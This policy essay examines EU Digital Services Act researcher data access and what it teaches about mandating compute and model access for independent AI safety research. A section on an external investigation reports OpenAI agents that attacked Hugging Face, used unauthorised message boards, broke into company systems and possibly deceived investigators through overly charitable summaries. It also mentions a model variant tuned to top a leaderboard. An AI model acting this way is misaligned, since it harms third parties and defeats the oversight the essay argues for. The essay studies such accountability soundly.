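*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes an application that their team submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair advantage in Romania's 2024 presidential election. A Romanian court had annulled that election, and the Commission was already investigating TikTok over it.

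The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The team had failed five of the seven criteria:

- They had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority.
- They had written too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that their security was good enough.
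- They had not justified the data and time periods they asked for.
- They had not explained how they would publish results while protecting personal data.

These applicants were well prepared by academic standards. Two had taken part in a pilot programme on how Article 40 should work, and their data plans followed standards that research funders had accepted before. If they failed on five criteria, a doctoral student applying alone would have had little chance.

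Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought social media data, on subjects including illegal content, advertising and AI features. At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators had still approved no applications by 16 September, according to the talk that Bruns summarised.

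No approval appears to have followed by early December 2026. The non-public route has therefore probably delivered no data in its first 13 months.

### Public data and the fine on X

Researchers have had more success with public data, although their success depends heavily on the platform. According to another of Bruns' conference summaries, applicants' reports to a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin suggest that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. These proportions are rough because applicants choose whether to report their results.

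Approval doesn't guarantee useful data either. Halil and colleagues note that researchers have criticised TikTok's research API for inaccurate figures and for restrictions on how long they may keep data and whom they may share it with. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

X is the only platform that the European Commission has fined so far over researchers' access to data. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the fine, issued on 5 December 2025, was the first under the Digital Services Act. Researchers' access accounted for €40 million of the fine, which also covered X's paid "blue checkmarks" and its advertising records.

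In January 2026, Republicans on a US House committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision as evidence of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision's account of how X handled applications. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing them and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It would also ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another.

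The decision settled several questions in researchers' favour. X may not steer them towards its paid API, which cost $5,000 or more a month for equivalent access, or reject them because they work outside the EU or don't belong to an institution. It also may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public posts from its website. Researchers don't need X's permission before they start, but X can still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher then has to show that they qualify.

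The Commission required X to produce an action plan by mid-April 2026. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February, objecting among other things to how the Commission gave it access to the evidence (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026, *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*).

The Commission has accepted commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress instead of fining it. It made commitments from Meta binding on 30 November 2026, but its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* mentions only users' reports and complaints. The finding about Meta's treatment of researchers therefore seems unresolved after more than a year.

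### Why the non-public route has been so slow

No application is known to have reached a platform, so the obstacles so far have come from the procedure and the institutions that run it, rather than from the platforms.

The first was the gap between the law and its detailed rules. The Commission planned to adopt these rules in early 2024 but adopted them only on 2 July 2025, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025). Researchers could not use the portal until three years after the Act became law. The Irish regulator's guidance for applicants came later still. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported it on 20 February 2026, the day after the Dutch team was refused.

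Ireland is also a bottleneck. Most of the large platforms have their EU base there, so a single national authority has to vet most of the applications in Europe. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that weak applications make this worse, because each one takes up a place in the queue.

Article 40 applications must meet a much higher standard of proof than academics are used to. Researchers write funding applications mostly for other academics, but in an Article 40 application they ask a public authority to issue a legal demand that a platform can challenge in court. Goanta and Iamnitchi now think universities should treat it as an institutional application and involve lawyers, security officers and data protection officers from the start. Few researchers know whom to ask for this help, and a team from two universities also needs a contract that settles who is liable for a leak.

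Researchers get no funding for the work of applying for data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win a grant and need a grant to spend months applying for data. Early-career researchers and poorer universities suffer most, as they do when they apply for supercomputer time without earlier results.

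Platform resistance will probably matter more once regulators start issuing requests. Pierri and colleagues met with several platforms during the pilot programme and found them reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers propose hypotheses and the platforms test them, a model that critics associate with Meta's 2020 election studies. Some platforms hinted at legal action against researchers.

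The Act also never defines "data", which leaves platforms room to argue about what they must share. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by interpreting the word as ready-made, anonymous statistics. Researchers can't easily ask for anything else, because they don't know what a platform holds. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial.

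### The case for giving the system more time

Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that it is new and the data is sensitive. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected information about as many as 87 million Facebook users, and a political consultancy obtained it. A regulator that let something similar happen in its first year might discredit the whole scheme. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose own application failed, accept that access should come with strict safeguards.

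There are also signs of progress. National regulators are writing joint guidance, and the Commission official who spoke in May said the process was improving as applicants learned from one another. Each decision should make the criteria clearer. The fine on X shows the Commission will punish a platform that obstructs researchers, and the maximum penalty, 6% of worldwide turnover, would be a serious loss for any company.

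This explains a slow start better than a complete lack of approvals. Eighty working days from 19 May ended in early September, so all 49 applications filed by 19 May should have had a decision by the time of Weller's talk, unless the regulators had paused the deadline to ask for more information. They may well have, since several rounds of questions were common. If so, the 80-day limit gives researchers little protection.

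The evidence of enforcement is also weaker than it looks, because all of it concerns public data. X was required to provide that data from 2023 and was fined more than two years later. If the first platform to resist a request for non-public data delays for as long, a doctoral student who needs the data may have to change her topic.

### ChatGPT under the Act

Article 40 now covers an AI product directly, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). Companies have four months to comply after such a decision, so OpenAI's duties to researchers should begin in December 2026. A year before the decision, Pierri and colleagues had called for the Act to cover language models.

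This could let vetted researchers measure how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a teenager's delusions, both of which would probably count as systemic risks. They could ask for anonymised conversations or for OpenAI's own measurements.

However, she would face the same procedure as everyone else, probably at the same Irish regulator, since OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. OpenAI might argue that the listing covers only ChatGPT's search function. It would almost certainly argue that a model's parameters and activations are not "data", or that they are trade secrets. The Act doesn't mention helpful-only models, and it gives researchers no GPU-hours. Researchers could use it to get records of a deployed system, but they are unlikely to get access to the model itself.

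### Lessons that carry over to AI

If a law grants access without a working procedure, researchers can wait years to get it. If a compute mandate became law in January 2027 and followed the same timetable, researchers could first apply for non-public access in January 2030. A legislature could avoid this delay by including in the law a simple interim procedure that would take effect automatically if the detailed rules were late.

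The mandate should also share out the work of vetting. Besides setting standard terms for suppliers, it could have a central body approve each university's security arrangements once. Researchers would still need approval for each project, but they would not have to prove their university affiliation three times. A small grant for successful first-stage applicants would pay for the time needed to complete a full application. It would cost little compared with the compute and make the scheme less dependent on universities that already have legal staff available.

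The law should define what companies owe in terms that an outsider can check. This is easier for compute than for data, since there is little room to dispute what a GPU-hour on a named type of chip means. "Model access" is as vague as "data", and a company could meet a requirement for it with an ordinary API account. A mandate would therefore have to list the model versions and internal signals that researchers can request. Companies would also have to publish a catalogue of the versions they keep so that researchers know what to ask for.

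The Commission's ruling on scraping may be the most useful precedent, because it lets researchers start without applying to anyone. The equivalent in AI would be a legal safe harbour for researchers who test a model through an ordinary account. A company could not use its terms of service to forbid the tests, though it could ask a researcher to show that she qualified if her activity looked like an attack. The safe harbour would need no panel, and it would cost the company almost nothing if researchers paid for their own queries. It would not help researchers who need a helpful-only model or need to see a model's internals.

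### Where AI access differs

Much of the paperwork under Article 40 exists to protect personal data, and most alignment experiments involve little or no such data. A group that trains an open-weight model on public text doesn't need the same privacy assessment as a group that reads users' reported posts, so an application for GPU-hours could be far shorter. Requests for records of real chatbot conversations would still warrant the full procedure.

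Running costs matter much more for compute than for data. Once a platform has prepared a dataset, it can usually share it with another researcher at little extra cost, so the Act can admit everyone who meets the criteria. GPU-hours are limited, and each can be used only once. If the 49 applicants had each wanted 80,000 GPU-hours instead of data, they would have needed 3.9 million hours, worth $9.8 million at $2.50 each. Under a compute mandate, a regulator therefore has to rank good proposals and turn some away, which Article 40 never requires. The rule that X can't push researchers towards a paid service would also be harder to apply, since somebody has to pay for every hour.

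A leaked dataset can expose people's private lives, but a stolen helpful-only model could do more damage, so vetting for access to such a model would have to be at least as strict as under Article 40. The evaluators who need the deepest access would therefore wait the longest, even if researchers who only wanted GPU-hours got them within weeks.

Nationality could also be more of a problem with frontier models. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues) explains that access under Article 40 does not depend on where a researcher lives, so an American can apply on the same terms as a German. The export controls of June 2026 show that a government may treat access to a frontier model quite differently.

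Finally, AI models go out of date much faster than election records. A researcher can still learn a lot about the 2024 Romanian election from TikTok's data in 2027, if TikTok keeps it. A delay like the 114 days the Dutch team waited for a refusal would be much worse for someone evaluating a new model, which is another reason to approve the evaluator's tests before the model is released.

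## How suppliers can influence the research they support

Approving an evaluator's tests in advance stops a company from blocking them later, but the company can still influence research it agrees to support. It can pick researchers it expects to be friendly, limit their questions, control the system they examine, or delay and redact their findings. Researchers may also soften their criticism for fear of losing access. These are all forms of capture, in which research or oversight is skewed towards the interests of those it depends on or examines.

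The wording of a compute mandate would determine how much of this influence it removes. If the law only requires a company to provide compute, the company can still decide almost everything else.

| Channel of influence | What a well-drafted duty removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the researchers | The company's power to refuse an applicant | Researchers' existing ties to the industry |
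| Narrowing the questions | The company's power to approve each project | Researchers' ignorance of what to ask about |
| Controlling the system under test | Little, unless someone can inspect the system | The company's control of its own servers |
| Delaying or redacting results | Open-ended vetoes | Disputes over what is secret or dangerous |
| Fear of losing access | The threat to withdraw the mandated allocation | Hopes of grants, jobs and early access |

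### What sponsorship does to medical research

The best measurements of a sponsor's influence come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

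The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who looked only at the methods would therefore have missed the difference. Some of that difference may be innocent, since a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial of a drug it expects to fail. But a sponsor can also compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

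These figures may not apply to AI safety, where researchers mostly look for harms. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers that let them compare results on harms, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have had a large effect in either direction or none. Drug companies also often design the trials and employ the people who run them. A university group that trains an open-weight model on mandated GPU-hours would be much freer, while an evaluator whom a company selects and pays is closer to the position of the medical researchers.

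### Choosing the researchers

Many AI academics had financial ties to large technology companies well before the current access programmes. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked for such ties among 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. They could trace the funding of 83, and 48 of those (58%) had received money from at least one of 14 companies. If none of the other 52 had received such money, the proportion would be 36%. The count covers whole careers, so it includes people whose only tie was an old student fellowship.

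More recently, Max Martin Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) counted papers instead of people. They found that the share of papers with industry funding, among about 49,800 from ten leading AI conferences, rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. That is far below 58%, but a professor with one company grant may write dozens of papers without company money. The data end in 2022, and nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for safety researchers since companies began giving out credits on a large scale.

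A mandate that excluded everyone who had ever taken company money would lose many of the best-qualified applicants. It would make more sense to require applicants to disclose company funding and to bar them from testing a company that had funded them recently.

Companies currently choose the evaluators who get the deepest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on that company financially or operationally.

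These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself. It will pay Accenture for the work, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding a better arrangement. Accenture is so large that the fee can hardly make it dependent on Anthropic, but the two companies also announced a business partnership in December 2025, which gives Accenture another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

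METR avoids part of this problem because it is funded by donations, although it also accepts free access and tokens from the companies it assesses. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's small staff, access that Anthropic can revoke, and METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

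That comparison is a fair standard for a permanent system. It doesn't show that METR has softened any finding, and in such a small field it would be difficult to recruit experts with no friends at the companies. Anthropic's freedom to choose is a more serious problem, and it extends to public bodies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A legal duty could remove this choice. Friendships and the hope of a job would remain, but anonymous review of proposals would reduce their influence on selection.

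### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta's studies of the 2020 US election show how a company can influence research even when respected academics control the papers. Meta, then called Facebook, let 17 outside academics work with its researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over what the papers concluded. The teams registered their plans before they analysed the results. But Meta's staff handled the raw data.

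One experiment involved more than 20,000 consenting Facebook users. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first, while Facebook's algorithm ranked posts as usual for the others. The chronological feed contained more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, but it had no significant effect on polarisation. The first papers, published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023, attracted wide attention because many people blamed the algorithm for dividing Americans.

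The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, judged the studies rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Meta had influenced which studies came first and how the work proceeded. More fundamentally, Wagner thought the academics did not know enough about Meta's data and software to know what they were missing.

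A dispute in 2024 made his warning look well founded. In a letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta's emergency measures against misinformation around the election had overlapped with the experiment. They estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24%. Users with the normal algorithm had therefore seen less misinformation than usual. Pierri and colleagues conclude that the research made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were, because it did not disclose the temporary changes. One of Pierri's co-authors also worked on the letter, so this is not independent confirmation.

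The comparison between the two groups was still valid for those three months, and Meta had publicly acknowledged some of its emergency measures at the time. But it would be a mistake to apply the result to the ordinary algorithm. A mandate could help prevent this mistake with fairly little effort by requiring companies to give researchers a dated record of every relevant change to a system during a study. Without that record, even academics who choose their own questions could misinterpret their results.

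### When the company supplies the test object

Companies can also supply a version of a model that differs from the one customers get. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and its announcement mentioned this only briefly. LMArena later tested the version anyone could download, which came 32nd.

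Volkswagen went much further by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. One of these cars was used in a 2014 experiment on the effects of exhaust on monkeys, commissioned by a research group funded by German carmakers. The laboratory's scientists did not know about the software. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University had tested diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They had hired or borrowed their cars, so the manufacturer had no chance to prepare them.

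An AI researcher can copy this method by testing a model through an ordinary customer account and comparing the results with those from her research account. The method doesn't work for unreleased or helpful-only models, which no customer can use, so a regulator would still have to check those on the company's servers.

### Six days at OpenAI

The terms of access matter most when outsiders investigate a company's own failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI allowed two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. Goyal and colleagues call this the sole external investigation. They add that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical incidents narrowly.

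Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their terms with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment. They could describe the general scope and conditions of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

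The two sides agreed on seven questions, which the report published by METR (2026) sets out. These covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed

OpenAI asked for the last question, which is reasonable but could shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The agreement left out questions that many safety researchers would have wanted to start with: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

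OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. But its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to break into the company's own systems after 13 July.

The original plan gave the investigators two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and each time they substantially expanded and revised their report. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they received a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. If a company had held the investigators to the original agreement, their report could have been much thinner even if the company had refused none of their requests.

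To check whether the data were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The check isn't perfect, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but a similar check might have exposed the missing users in Facebook's earlier dataset much sooner.

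The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could read what the model had done without being able to rerun it under different conditions to learn why.

The work also depended on OpenAI's compute. The investigators used roughly $400,000 in free API credits over the six days, equal to 400 of the company's standard research awards. OpenAI also raised their rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. With more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed mistakes and overly charitable summaries in the agents' work, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.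 Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken the investigation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) called the data and staff interviews "an excellent precedent". *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Both reactions make sense because OpenAI gave outsiders far more than the law required, and the public learned a good deal as a result, but the company decided what the outsiders could investigate. A law could let investigators set the scope and require the company to preserve the model for supervised tests. The law could also provide credits for a rival company's model, so that investigators would not have to analyse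 the evidence with one of the models under investigation.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In private negotiations, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

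Having employees observe evaluators would protect a company's secrets, but it would also show the company which problems the evaluators were pursuing. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would make it harder to compare the companies. Reuters also reports that the information a company most wants to protect can be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, and better contracts may not solve this problem.

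METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

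They can't check the conclusions, though, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined on 4 December. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy. He accepted the commercial reasons for not publishing the report but argued that they did not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises AI.

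*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for openness. Cotra, who also took part in the OpenAI investigation, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on how to count money, but where experts still disagree about the method, other researchers need to see the evidence.

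When nobody limits them, sponsors of medical research can use contracts to control data and publication. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined the plans for 44 industry trials in Denmark from the mid-1990s. In half of them, the sponsor owned the data, had the right to approve the manuscript, or both, and none of the published articles mentioned these restrictions. Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as her sponsor's brand. Her contract required the company's consent to publish, and the article appeared in 1997, about seven years after she had finished the study.

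### The fear of losing access

Researchers who drop a question for fear of upsetting a supplier leave no record, so nobody knows how often this happens. There is better evidence that the fear is reasonable. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers. Facebook cited its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official publicly rejected that explanation. X later sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024.

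AI companies have also cut off users' access. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether it would reproduce frames from well-known films. He could continue by opening new accounts, but an academic with a large compute allocation and two doctoral students who depend on it has much more to lose.

A mandate would remove the most direct threat, because the company could not end an allocation guaranteed by law. But it would protect researchers less the more they needed beyond the legal minimum. If the law guaranteed GPU-hours and ordinary API access while the company still gave helpful-only models to researchers it liked, academics who wanted those models would have reason to stay on good terms with the company.

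### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

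The technical part is harder to run, because someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or another trusted third party could approve researchers in advance, and that suspended users should be able to appeal. The company would then no longer decide who gets access, but the model would not be open to everyone.

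Uptake has been partial, and no leading developer appears to have made both of the original commitments to researchers in general. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety testing from a law against bypassing technical protections, largely because it doubted that this law was what hindered researchers. In 2025 the EU's Code of Practice protected selected evaluators from retaliation. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard AI safe harbour that companies can adopt.

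A safe harbour would have helped Southen but not the OpenAI investigators, who needed internal records. Safe harbours cost so little that a legislature could pass one long before it decides who should pay for compute.

### A guaranteed right to publish

A right to publish needs an exception for findings that are too dangerous to release in full, but a company could try to use it for findings that are merely embarrassing.

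A law could deal with this by listing the permitted grounds for redaction and setting a deadline, such as the EU Code's 30 business days. After that, the company would have to persuade an outside body to extend the delay. The researcher could disclose that she had been asked to remove something and say how much it mattered to her conclusions, as METR did. She would also deposit the full version with the outside body, so that regulators and legislators could read it in confidence.

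Commercial secrets are harder to handle than dangerous methods. Anthropic may well be sincere in arguing that some evidence could speed up its rivals, and faster competition could make AI more dangerous. But if this risk were always enough to justify redaction, the public would learn least about the most advanced work. An arbiter could ask whether a less precise version, such as a range instead of an exact figure, would protect the secret while supporting the conclusion.

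### The Health Effects Institute

Safe harbours and publication rights limit what a company can do to a researcher. The Health Effects Institute in Boston goes further by acting as an intermediary between companies and researchers. It was founded in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle emissions, when carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's science. The two sides split its core funding equally, and the carmakers divide their half according to sales.

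The institute keeps its sponsors away from individual studies, though they can comment on its broad research plans. An independent board governs it. A Research Committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees projects, and a separate Review Committee, which has no part in choosing them, assesses the finished work. The institute publishes every result, favourable or not, with the reviewers' commentary, and takes no position on what the government should do.

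Its best-known test involved Harvard's Six Cities study. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The EPA relied on this work when it proposed strict limits on fine particles, which could cost industry billions of dollars. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

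Harvard and the other parties turned to the institute, which chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through an open competition. His team received the confidential records, audited them against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the analysis. In 2000 they reported a ratio of 1.28, almost the same as Harvard's. They also tried many statistical models and found that the association was weaker among better-educated people. They reanalysed a second, larger study too, and found that sulphur dioxide explained some of the effect.

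Carmakers helped pay for a review that confirmed a finding many companies disliked. This kind of review would suit disputes such as the one over METR's redacted report, because a team that neither side controlled could examine the evidence without making it public.

The institute's reanalysis took about three years and finished after the EPA had issued its new standard in 1997. It also did not end the political argument, since a House committee subpoenaed the underlying data in 2013. In AI, developers would release several generations of models during a three-year review.

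Scientific caution can also favour a sponsor. In 1999 an expert panel at the institute decided that studies of railway workers were not good enough to calculate how many lung cancers diesel exhaust caused. The panel may well have been right, but the uncertainty suited companies that opposed tighter rules. In 2015 another panel judged newer studies of truck drivers and miners good enough for that calculation. Joint funding creates a different risk, because either sponsor could weaken the institute by withdrawing. A government hostile to regulation might do so.

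A version of the Health Effects Institute for compute could collect a levy from AI companies in proportion to their compute and match it with public money. One committee could allocate the funds and another could review the research. A levy would pay for GPU-hours but would not give researchers access to closed models. The Health Effects Institute can sample the air or buy a car without a manufacturer's help, but the new body would need legal power to demand access to these models.

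### The case for close cooperation

The main objection to this separation is that it could leave researchers badly informed. Someone who has never seen how a company trains its models may spend a year on a question that its staff could have answered in an afternoon. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their reasoning. It hopes this will close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

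The evidence supports much of this. The OpenAI investigators learned from conversations with nine of the company's researchers, and they found additional data useful partly because staff explained how it had been collected. In Meta's case, the academics had trouble because they knew too little about the platform. A more distant team with the same data would probably have known even less.

However, a researcher can get information from a company without giving it a veto. OpenAI's staff could have answered the same questions if the investigators had chosen the scope themselves, and Meta could have told the academics about its temporary changes without influencing which studies came first. The law can require companies to provide documents and technical help while another body controls selection and publication. Companies might then be less candid, particularly if their lawyers sat in on every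 meeting, so some voluntary cooperation would still help.

Researchers also don't all need the same relationship with a company. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with a larger group of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. The embedded evaluators can confirm that the auditors are testing the right model and warn them about changes that would distort their results. They can also tell the body that allocates compute which questions deserve study, without revealing the trade secrets that prompted those questions.
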